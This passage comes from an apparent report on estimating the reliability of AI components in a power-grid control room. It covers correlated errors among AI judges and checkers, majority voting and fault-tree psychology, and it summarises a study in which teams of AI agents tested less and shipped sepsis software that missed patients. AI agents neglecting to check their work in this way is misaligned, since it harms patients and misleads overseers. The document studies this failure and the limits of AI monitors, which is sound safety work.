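With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so an analyst should not replace nine checkers with two independent ones in a fault tree. The judges were also wrong about a third of the time, far more often than a usable grid checker would be, and Kohli had deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. However, the result was hardly better, at 2.67 effective votes, on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94.

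Majority votes perform worse than hoped partly because they weight weak and strong models equally. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of very different quality. On a hard test, the majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best member of the group. But when the models had similar accuracy, three different models outperformed repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

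*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also supports choosing members carefully. It compared 200 groups of models selected for diversity with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was 0.2 per 100 questions on a benchmark about common misconceptions and 1.4 on one about consistent reasoning. It was largest, at 4.3, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also gave fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. This could be a good trade for a control room, where an operator can review instructions on which the checkers reach no majority.

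### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Many AI components that utilities already use produce numbers, for which shared errors have a different form. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the correlation was similar (0.78) after Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were confidently right.

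The correlation can be nearly this high even between unrelated forecasters, because the same outcome enters each one's error. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random probabilities between 0% and 100%, and half the questions resolve as yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast adds 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. Spiro compares 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. That comparison is informative only if the human figures were calculated the same way on similar questions.

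The models' shared bias is more useful evidence. All three overestimated the chance of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points. Similarly, if a utility averaged three demand forecasts that all tended to be too low, the average would fluctuate less but still be too low.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a better measure of the correlation itself. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extreme answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after removing the models' shared tendency to err more when the true number was larger. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that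 model's average for the question, so averaging them removes only the random variation.

### Different developers and shared errors

Buying models from several developers may not protect an operator from shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type, the correlation was also lower across families, but this rate was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%, partly because some families contributed only a single, less accurate model.

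Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would therefore learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made each model. The other evidence supports this. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Colombian study, models grouped by ability instead of developer, so Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

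Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both claims share an error. A grid operator could ask checkers whether an instruction would overload a line and, separately, whether it would not.

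The count is only a lower bound on shared errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it captured between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. No analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish these errors from correct agreement. Checkers that have learned to be consistent may therefore have a lower count without making fewer errors.

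### Apparent structure from prompts, seeds and answer letters

The way a test is run can also make models appear to share a gap in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that tend to be right or wrong together. He first gave single models the same questions many times. In 12 runs, each answer had its own random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices), and he found no such groups. In three other runs, all the questions in each pass through the questions shared either one seed or one set of worked examples in the prompt, and groups appeared every time. One model had copied the answer letters from the examples.

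Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions, with the options in four different orders. The largest pattern beyond overall ability depended on the position of the correct answer, not the content of the question. It came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order and so seemed to know the answers to some questions. When Ali required a model to be right in all four orders, only a weak pattern remained, and it depended on two pairs of nearly identical models and perhaps on Llama-3.2-1B.

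This finding weakens the claim that models fail together because they lack the same facts, but it does not show that joint failures are rare. Ali's method sets aside the tendency of all models to find some questions harder than others, which is enough to make redundant checkers fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theorem. The finding also raises doubts about studies that count matching wrong options without changing the order of the options, since two models that favour the same letter will match more often. Label order does not explain Kohli's result, because the effective number of votes was almost the same after the labels were reversed (2.15, compared with 2.18 before).

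An effect that misleads a researcher may still be a real hazard for an operator. For example, if three checkers run with the same prompt, and its examples push them all towards approval, the prompt is a shared cause of failure and belongs in the fault tree, even though the resulting errors are not evidence of what the models know.

### Three models and a voter that can fail

Tunctürk and colleagues combined several of these elements in one estimate. Their system reads a page from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models each read the same page, and a voter keeps every statement that at least two of them report. Each model processed each of nine substances ten times, and three of the calls failed because of server errors.

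The researchers used HIP-LLM to turn the test results into an interval for each model. They assumed that 20% of future substances would have one hazard statement and 80% would have several. They then calculated the failure probability of the vote from the three models' intervals, and separately estimated it from the voted answers themselves:

| Component | Failures in the test | Estimated failure probability |
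|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05%–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2%–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9%–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the models | – | 3.6%–6.2% |
| Vote, measured from its answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2%–5.0% |

The calculation treats the voter as a component that can fail by itself with probability v:

Pr(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × Pr(at least two models fail)

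However many models are added, the system's failure probability cannot fall below the voter's, v, which the researchers assumed was 0.1% for the main result. At the lower ends of the intervals for substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini fails 0.03% of the time, Gemini 10.2% and Qwen 42.3%. If their failures are independent, at least two fail 4.3% of the time, almost always Gemini and Qwen (0.102 × 0.423). Including the voter's failures raises this to 4.4%. The same calculation at the upper ends gives 6.9%. For substances with one statement, the range is 0.1% to 3.4%. Weighting the two groups by 80% and 20%, respectively, gives the 3.6% to 6.2% in the table.

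Voting protected the system against its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The two weaker models could outvote GPT-5-mini, which never failed in the test. A less reliable voter would remove much of the remaining benefit. With v at 5%, the system's range becomes 8.3% to 10.8%, which is only slightly better than Gemini alone.

The researchers also added a common-cause term, a version of the beta factor defined as a fraction of the best model's failure probability. Raising this fraction from zero to 100% lifted the upper end of the system's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely failed. Dependence could still matter, because the term cannot represent a weakness that Gemini and Qwen share but GPT-5-mini does not. If Qwen failed whenever Gemini did, the vote would fail on at least 10% of substances with several statements, instead of the calculated 4% to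 7%.

The calculated and measured ranges overlap, which gives some support to building a system estimate from tests of its parts. But both ranges came from the same runs, so the comparison checks their consistency and does not test predictions of new cases. If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together about three times, but they never did. This is little evidence about how their failures depend on each other, because all of Gemini's failures involved one substance and Qwen's involved three. With seven substances in this group, there is a 57% chance that the two models would have no failed substance in common even if their failures were unrelated.

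The intervals also leave out sampling uncertainty and treat repeated readings as separate tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the interval for the vote widened to 4.8%–40.7% and that for GPT-5-mini to 0.4%–33.5%. These intervals overlap so much that the test cannot show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

The vote failed once, in a way that nobody had included in the calculation beforehand. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, but Qwen omitted a statement for acetone. An analyst could easily add this kind of failure to the calculation.

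### When agents check less because others are present

All the calculations so far assume that a checker has the same miss rate whether it works alone or in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, give a reason to doubt this. They gave the same programming task to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

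Software built by teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix the problem once they noticed it. Each tended to keep to its assigned part of the work. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are slower to help when others are present.

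Across all five models, a single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. They observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the analysis does not prove that less checking caused the gap. Teams also did worse on a second task, involving a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, but the same behaviours explained only 16% of the difference.

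Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The experiments tested a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of an agent working alone.

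These teams divided a job into parts, whereas the three checkers in the control room all judge the same instruction. There is no obvious reason for a checker to become less careful if it has no information about the others. The risk is greater if its prompt mentions that two others will also review the instruction, or if it is shown another's approval. A miss rate measured by testing one checker alone may therefore be too low, so an operator should measure it with the checkers arranged as they will be in service.

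A single checker in the control room misses 5% of wrong instructions. If working in a group raised each checker's miss rate above about 13.5%, a 2-of-3 vote would let through more wrong instructions than one checker working alone, even if the three checkers' errors were independent.

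## Experiments on how people judge the chance that something will fail

An analyst with no test results for an AI component has to rely on someone's judgement of how often it fails. Even an analyst with good test results has to decide which failures to include in the fault tree. Psychologists have studied errors in both tasks since the 1970s. People misjudge the chance that at least one of several listed failures will happen, and they overlook failures that are not on the list. An analyst can correct the first error by calculating the combined probability, but the calculation will still omit any failure left out of the fault tree.

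### Betting on marbles and buttons

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people underestimate disjunctive failure, where any one fault is enough. Their evidence included an experiment that Bar-Hillel published in 1973. Participants chose between pairs of bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble going back before the next draw:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
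|---|---|
| Red on a single draw, when 50% of the marbles are red | 50% |
| Red on all seven draws, when 90% are red | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| Red at least once in seven draws, when 10% are red | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |

Most participants preferred the 48% bet (drawing seven reds in a row) to the 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% bet (drawing at least one red in seven draws), so both times they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring, in which people start from a number in the question and adjust it too little. People overestimate the chance of seven reds because they start from the 90% chance of red on each draw, and underestimate the chance of at least one red because they start from 10%. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to underestimate the chance of a nuclear reactor malfunctioning for the same reason, since it can malfunction if any essential component fails.

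These choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who thinks the 52% bet has a 49% chance of winning makes the same choice as someone who thinks it has a 20% chance. Applying the marble results to reactors was also an extrapolation, since Bar-Hillel's participants were school-age students.

In *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, Yousif and Keil (2020) described to adults recruited online a jar of 20, 100 or 300 marbles, one of them red. They asked for the chance of drawing the red marble at least once in as many draws as there were marbles, with each marble put back after it was drawn. The correct answer is 64% for 20 marbles and 63% for 100 or 300. On average, participants underestimated the chance, answering 42%, 38% and 38%.

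They then put the same problem in terms of a button that pays out, on average, on one press in 20, 100 or 300. The average answers rose by 19, 25 and 31 percentage points, which made them roughly correct. In other versions of the button problem, people overestimated the chance of winning. When participants divided 100% between winning nothing, winning once and winning more than once, they gave 25% to winning nothing, although the true figure was 37%. When choosing between bets, 71 of 100 people preferred a button bet with a 63% chance of winning to a simple bet with a 65% chance. With marbles, 74 of 100 had preferred a simple 60% bet to a 64% marble bet.

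Anchoring alone can't explain this reversal, because the numbers in the two problems are the same. Yousif and Keil suggest that people imagine the button as holding a stock of prizes that must eventually come out, while putting a marble back reminds them that earlier draws don't affect the next one. Nobody knows whether an engineer would think about 20 AI functions over several years more like the button or the marbles, so we can't predict from these experiments whether the engineer would guess too low or too high.

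People also make the more basic mistake of judging "A or B" to be less likely than A or B alone, which is impossible. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) asked 174 students to rank events by likelihood. One set included a peace treaty between Syria and Israel, a top-ten finish for a television show, and one or the other happening. The students ranked the "or" event below at least one of its parts more than 80% of the time, and writing "A or B, or both" made no detectable difference. The rankings looked as though the students had averaged the two likelihoods. An engineer who did this would judge a system to be safer after adding an unlikely failure to the list of ways it could fail. However, Carlson and Yates note that three earlier studies had found few such errors.

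People often overestimate the chance of a single event when it is rare. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports people's estimates of the annual number of American deaths from 41 causes. Participants generally overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism (183 a year, when the true figure was 2), and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as diabetes (1,476, when it was 38,950). Component failures in a well-run system are rare, so an engineer without data might overestimate the probability of each one and still underestimate the effect of combining them.

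An analyst who uses a fault tree avoids the combination error because the formula for an OR gate combines the parts' failure probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's warning applies mainly to people who judge a complex system as a whole, such as a manager who approves an AI tool because each of its parts seems reliable.

### Branches missing from the tree

The classic study of overlooked failures is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). The researchers showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided them among the branches. Other students did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. If these students had noticed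 what was missing, they would have assigned its share of the trips to "all other problems".

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues give the results:

| Participants | Branches removed | Share "all other" should have received | Share it did receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | – | 7.8% |
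| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 13 mechanics | None | – | 6.0% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still visible. Among the students who saw no starting, ignition or mischief branch, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

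The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems too strong given this difference. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern. People who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

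The figures for what "all other" should have received come from the participants who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the two trees led to inconsistent judgements, but not which were closer to the truth. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower probability for the top event, which was the car failing to start for any reason.

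Suppose an analyst estimates the named branches correctly and then scales up the total to allow for "all other". On the mechanics' figures, the analyst would believe the named branches make up 78.5% of failures when they should make up 56%, so the total would be too low by a factor of 1.4. The students' figures give factors of 1.6 and 2.0. These errors are small compared with the 70-fold increase in the invented control room when all 23 components shared one base model.

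For AI components the error could be much larger. The mechanics had surely seen faulty starters and ignition systems and just didn't think of them, whereas an analyst of a new AI agent may never have seen the failures that are missing from the tree. If the named branches covered only a tenth of all failures and the analyst still gave 21.5% to "all other", the estimated total would be too low by a factor of almost eight.

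Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low "all other" figures:

- Availability: people find it hard to think of causes that the tree does not show them.
- Ambiguity: some causes fit more than one branch, so people count them under a branch they can see.
- Credibility: people trust the tree's author to have included everything important.

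The researchers varied the story behind the tree to test the effect of its credibility, and separately observed how participants thought of causes and sorted them into branches. Availability was a broad source of error, and any ambiguity that the tree's designers could not remove added to it. Credibility explained none of the underestimation. This finding strengthens the 1978 result, because participants could reasonably have trusted a tree that an expert appeared to have drawn. Reviewers need help thinking of the missing causes, and the finding suggests that warning them about gaps will make little difference. The 1978 instructions already said that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

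### How splitting a branch changes the estimate

Even when two trees cover exactly the same failures, people may give different estimates if one tree shows more detail. Tversky and Koehler set out a general account of this in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

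P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. Splitting a description into a list of parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support because the list reminds people of possibilities or draws attention to them.

Suppose an engineer gives "an AI function causes an outage this year" a support of 1 and "no AI function causes an outage" a support of 9. The judged probability of an outage is 1/10, or 10%. An analyst then replaces the first description with "bad data, a faulty update or a misread instruction causes an outage", and the engineer gives each of the three causes a support of 0.5. The judged probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the system. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the first description were left unchanged and a list of safeguards raised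 the support for "no outage" from 9 to 12, the judged probability would fall to 1/13, or about 8%.

The possibilities that people consider first can also affect the judgment of experienced professionals. In one experiment, 32 people who had planned searches for missing persons judged how likely it was that a missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left thought this more likely than those who first considered ways the person could still be inside.

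The theory also predicts that separate estimates for three or more possibilities will add up to more than 100%. When people judge one possibility, they group the others together. Brenner and Koehler explain in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that this lowers the perceived support for the others and so inflates the estimate for the one being judged. If a utility asked three experts what share of AI failures comes from one cause each, with the first judging bad data, the second software updates, and the third operators, the answers could easily total 130%, and the analyst would have to scale them down.

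According to *Support Theory*, the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. It may therefore help to ask an engineer how many months out of 1,000 would include a failure. This does not eliminate the effect, which also appeared in the car experiment, where participants divided up a count of 100 delayed trips.

Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its estimated probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) varied whether the listed examples were typical of their category. Typical examples had no effect, and atypical ones reduced the judged probability. For example, people may think death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" is less likely than death from disease, because the list draws their attention to less common causes. Support theory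 in its 1994 form can't explain this reduction.

The lists that lowered estimates have the same form as a fault tree branch with a few named causes and a catch-all for the rest. An analyst who names three unusual ways a language model could fail, then adds "any other model failure", may get a lower estimate from experts than one who asks only about model failure. Adding detail to a tree is therefore not always cautious. It helps most when the added branches are common failures that people would otherwise forget.

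### Evidence on engineers and other experts

The participants in the marble, button and ranking experiments were students, university staff, clients of a law office and online volunteers, not engineers or risk analysts. The claim that experts underestimate the chance of disjunctive failure is therefore extrapolated from lay people, who did not always make this error in the button experiments. There is more direct evidence that experts overlook branches missing from a fault tree, but it comes from only 29 mechanics and a tree about cars.

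There is also evidence that experts are too confident in their estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all predicting the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled them all.

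Larger experiments with other participants found the same problem. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. They point out that the 1975 reactor study used the same procedure to set its uncertainty ranges. In another experiment, 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to one, they were right 90% of the time.

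*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) reviews what research on human judgement means for safety assessment. Strigini acknowledges that his sources favour a pessimistic view and that scholars disagree about how well people handle probabilities. He expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding mistakes in a design, because they recognise signs they have seen before, but less reliable at spotting omissions, such as a missing input to an OR gate. He trusts experts least when they estimate the probability of rare events, which is what analysts without failure data most need them to do.

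Strigini attributes this to how people acquire expertise. They need to see many similar cases, have relevant evidence, and find out whether their judgements were right. An engineer can compare an AI demand forecaster's predictions with actual consumption every day and may learn to judge its errors well, but may see an AI adviser for grid emergencies used only twice in a career. Nobody has seen enough systems run for a billion hours to recognise one that will fail less than once in that time. Strigini therefore finds it more reasonable to trust an expert who says that a system will miss such a target than one who says it will meet it, since the first expert has probably seen projects fail in this way.

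### When many cautious estimates multiply

Multiplying estimates for the separate steps of an accident can also make the accident seem less likely than it is. Suppose a wrong instruction has reached the grid and six further steps lead to a blackout. Each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, so the probability of a blackout is 0.9⁶, or 53%. An analyst who is reluctant to sound certain gives each step 70%. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, but their product is 12%, less than a quarter of the true probability.

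There is some experimental evidence for this kind of hedging. Tversky and Kahneman report a test in which people stated the odds that various quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, lay beyond given values. Events to which participants gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. The participants therefore gave about 66% to the opposite outcomes, which happened 74% of the time. Multiplying the stated figures would give 8% instead of 16% for a chain of six such outcomes, and 1.6% instead of 4.9% for a chain of ten.

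Treating the steps as unrelated causes a further error. In the earlier example of easy and hard instructions, a checker's chance of missing an error rose from 5% to 34% once another checker had missed it. A person who judges each step separately is likely to estimate 5% for both checkers. The analyst has to estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and that situation is hard to imagine when the earlier steps seem improbable. A chain also covers only one route to the accident, and there may be others.

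People who judge a chain of events as a whole tend instead to overestimate its probability, as the popularity of Bar-Hillel's 48% bet showed. Analysts can therefore benefit from asking experts for both the probability of each step and the overall probability. If the product of the step probabilities differs greatly from the overall estimate, the analyst can't tell from the gap alone which is wrong, but has reason to check for hedged step estimates, ignored dependence between steps, or omitted routes to failure.

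### Remedies

Calculating the combined probability is the most effective remedy, because it fully corrects errors in adding or multiplying probabilities. It works only if people can judge the parts better than the whole and the analyst knows how the parts depend on each other.

An explicit branch for all other failures is less reliable but still better than leaving them out. In the mechanics' case, an analyst who left them out would have underestimated the total by a factor of 1.8, and one who used the mechanics' figure by a factor of 1.4. Because people estimate this branch so poorly by intuition, an operator should look for other evidence. A utility, for example, could count how many of its past incidents had causes that were missing from the fault tree at the time.

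The operator can also calculate how large a remainder would change the decision. Suppose the control room is acceptable if the top event has a probability of at most 0.1% a month. The listed failures contribute 0.07%, which leaves 0.03% for everything else, or 30% of the total. The mechanics' missing branches and remainder made up 44% of their total. The control room would therefore pass only if its tree were more complete than the pruned tree for a car.

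Since people omit causes mainly because they don't think of them, prompts should help. Slovic and colleagues list ways experts have overlooked causes of disasters. Some experts failed to see how a system works as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Others failed to foresee how people respond to safety measures, as when levees encourage building on a flood plain. An analyst prompted to look for this second mistake in the control room might ask whether operators would stop reading instructions that three AI checkers had approved.

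Two teams could also draw the tree separately and compare their lists of failures. If one team lists 20 failures, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing from both lists. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the teams search independently, and both are likely to think of the same obvious failures.

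Better questions can improve the estimates. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups answered differently worded questions about how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die, and its typical answer was 13,011. Another estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and its answers were equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. The change of wording shifted the estimate about a hundredfold, far more than pruning the car tree did. An analyst who asks for a failure rate in only one form would not notice such a problem.

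The form of the question also affects how confident people appear. In Tversky and Kahneman's test, one group chose values that they thought the true quantity had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. It lay beyond them 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw typical values from the first group and gave the odds that the true quantity did not lie beyond them. They gave odds of 3 to 1, rather than the 9 to 1 implied by the first group's 10%, and were slightly too cautious. An analyst who asked an expert for both ranges and odds would see how much of the expert's confidence depends on the method.

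Training has had limited success in reducing overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and overconfidence, but still gave about a third of their answers odds of at least 50 to 1 of being right. Only 83% of those answers were right, when at least 98% should have been. Tversky and Kahneman report that rewarding people for accurate probabilities has not removed the problem either.

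An analyst can give more weight to experts who are already well calibrated instead of trying to improve every expert. To find them, the analyst asks questions with known answers and checks whether each expert's ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. This is most useful for quantities that resemble the test questions, such as tomorrow's forecast error. Judgements about rare failures are much harder to check. If an expert gives many components a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, checking those figures takes as much testing as the components would need without the expert.

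Slow feedback also makes poor questions hard to detect. *Eliciting Expert Judgment* (Fischhoff, 1983) contrasts air traffic control, where a misunderstanding may soon become visible, with employment surveys, which can produce biased answers for years before anyone notices. Estimates of rare AI failures are more like the surveys. Weighting the experts' estimates also doesn't account for failures that none of the experts considered.

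## Models of failures that spread from one component to another

A system can fail even when every component works as designed. Suppose that in the invented grid, line C has room for another 150 megawatts (MW). One AI function orders a transfer of 100 MW from line A to line C, and a second later another function orders a transfer of 100 MW from line B to line C. The checkers compare each order with the latest measurements, which do not yet include the first transfer. Each order is safe on its own, so the checkers correctly approve both, and line C ends up 50 MW over its limit. None of the 60 minimal cut sets covers this event, because no function issued a wrong instruction and no checker missed one.

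A standard fault tree records whether failures have happened, but not when or in what sequence. In this example the outcome depends on timing, because the checkers would have rejected the second order if it had come after the next measurement.

A fault tree also can't contain feedback. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) defines fault trees as acyclic graphs, so no path through a tree leads back to its starting point. If the loss of line C can overload line D, and vice versa, an analyst can't draw both causes in one tree.

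### Adding order and time to the tree

*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) credits Dugan and colleagues with inventing dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s to overcome some of these limits. They added new gates to the usual AND and OR gates:

- A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a particular order.
- A spare gate replaces a failed component with a spare, and fails when no spare is left.
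- A functional dependency gate makes several components fail as soon as a trigger, such as their power supply, does. In a variant that *One Net Fits All* (2018) describes, they fail only with some probability.
- A sequence gate allows failures to happen only in a fixed order.

Suppose an AI controller and its backup each fail at an average rate of 0.1 per month of operation. If the backup is a hot spare, which can fail as easily when idle as when in use, both fail within a month with probability (1 − e^(−0.1))², or 0.91%. An ordinary AND gate gives the same answer. A cold spare can fail only while it is active, according to *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018). Using one lowers the probability to 1 − 1.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.47%, because the backup has less time to fail.

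The order of failures has a similar effect. Suppose a switch hands control to a conventional system when the AI controller fails. The grid loses control if the switch breaks before the controller fails, but not if it breaks afterwards, because the conventional system has already taken over. An ordinary AND gate counts both orders. When both parts fail at the same rate, the two orders are equally likely, so the gate gives twice the correct probability.

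Each correction changes the estimate by only a factor of about two, and both make the calculation harder. Analysts usually solve dynamic trees with Markov models, which track the probability of every state the system can be in. The control room's 23 components have about 8.4 million combinations of working and failed parts, even before counting the different orders in which they can fail. A dynamic tree also needs rules for simultaneous failures, such as which of two controllers gets a shared spare if both fail at the same instant. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) notes that without such rules a dynamic tree may not fully specify the system's behaviour.

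Dynamic fault trees still cannot contain loops, and the analyst still has to draw every route by which a failure can spread. Their gates also respond only to failures, so they would not be triggered by the overload on line C, where every component worked.

### A branching model of cascades

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure makes further failures more likely. When a power line trips, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) models this process one line at a time. In this model, a line can trip next only if its load exceeds its limit, and the chance that it trips rises with the overload. A utility can fit this relationship to its own outage records.

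*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) models how disconnections caused by voltage spread. Each generator or transformer has a voltage margin before its protection disconnects it, and every disconnection uses up part of the others' margins. Suppose the loss of plant A uses up all of plant B's margin and 60% of plant C's, and the loss of plant B uses up another 50% of plant C's. All three plants then disconnect, although plant C would have survived the loss of either A or B alone. Adding the effects overestimates the spread when the disturbances don't peak at the same moment, so the method is a cautious way to screen for cascades.

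Such models need detailed network data and cover only the interactions that the modeller includes. Ren and Dobson (2008) argue in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* that detailed analysis cannot give the overall risk of cascades because too many of them are rare or complicated, especially when software and people are involved. They instead used a branching process, a statistical model that Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) had applied to blackouts in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*.

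In this model, each failure causes a random number of further failures in the next stage, with an average of λ. (Reliability engineers use the same letter for an hourly failure rate, but here it is an average count.) One initial failure leads on average to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the one after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the sum is finite:

Expected total per initial failure = 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

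If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for such counts, the model also gives the chance of a large cascade:

| λ | Average total failures | Chance of no further failures | Chance of at least 10 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 78% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1.4% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 47% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 19% |

The average can be misleading. When λ is 0.9, an initial failure produces a cascade of ten failures on average, including the first, but 41% of initial failures cause no others. Errors in λ matter more as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the average total from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. When λ is 1 or more, the model's average total is infinite, though a real cascade stops when it runs out of components or operators contain it.

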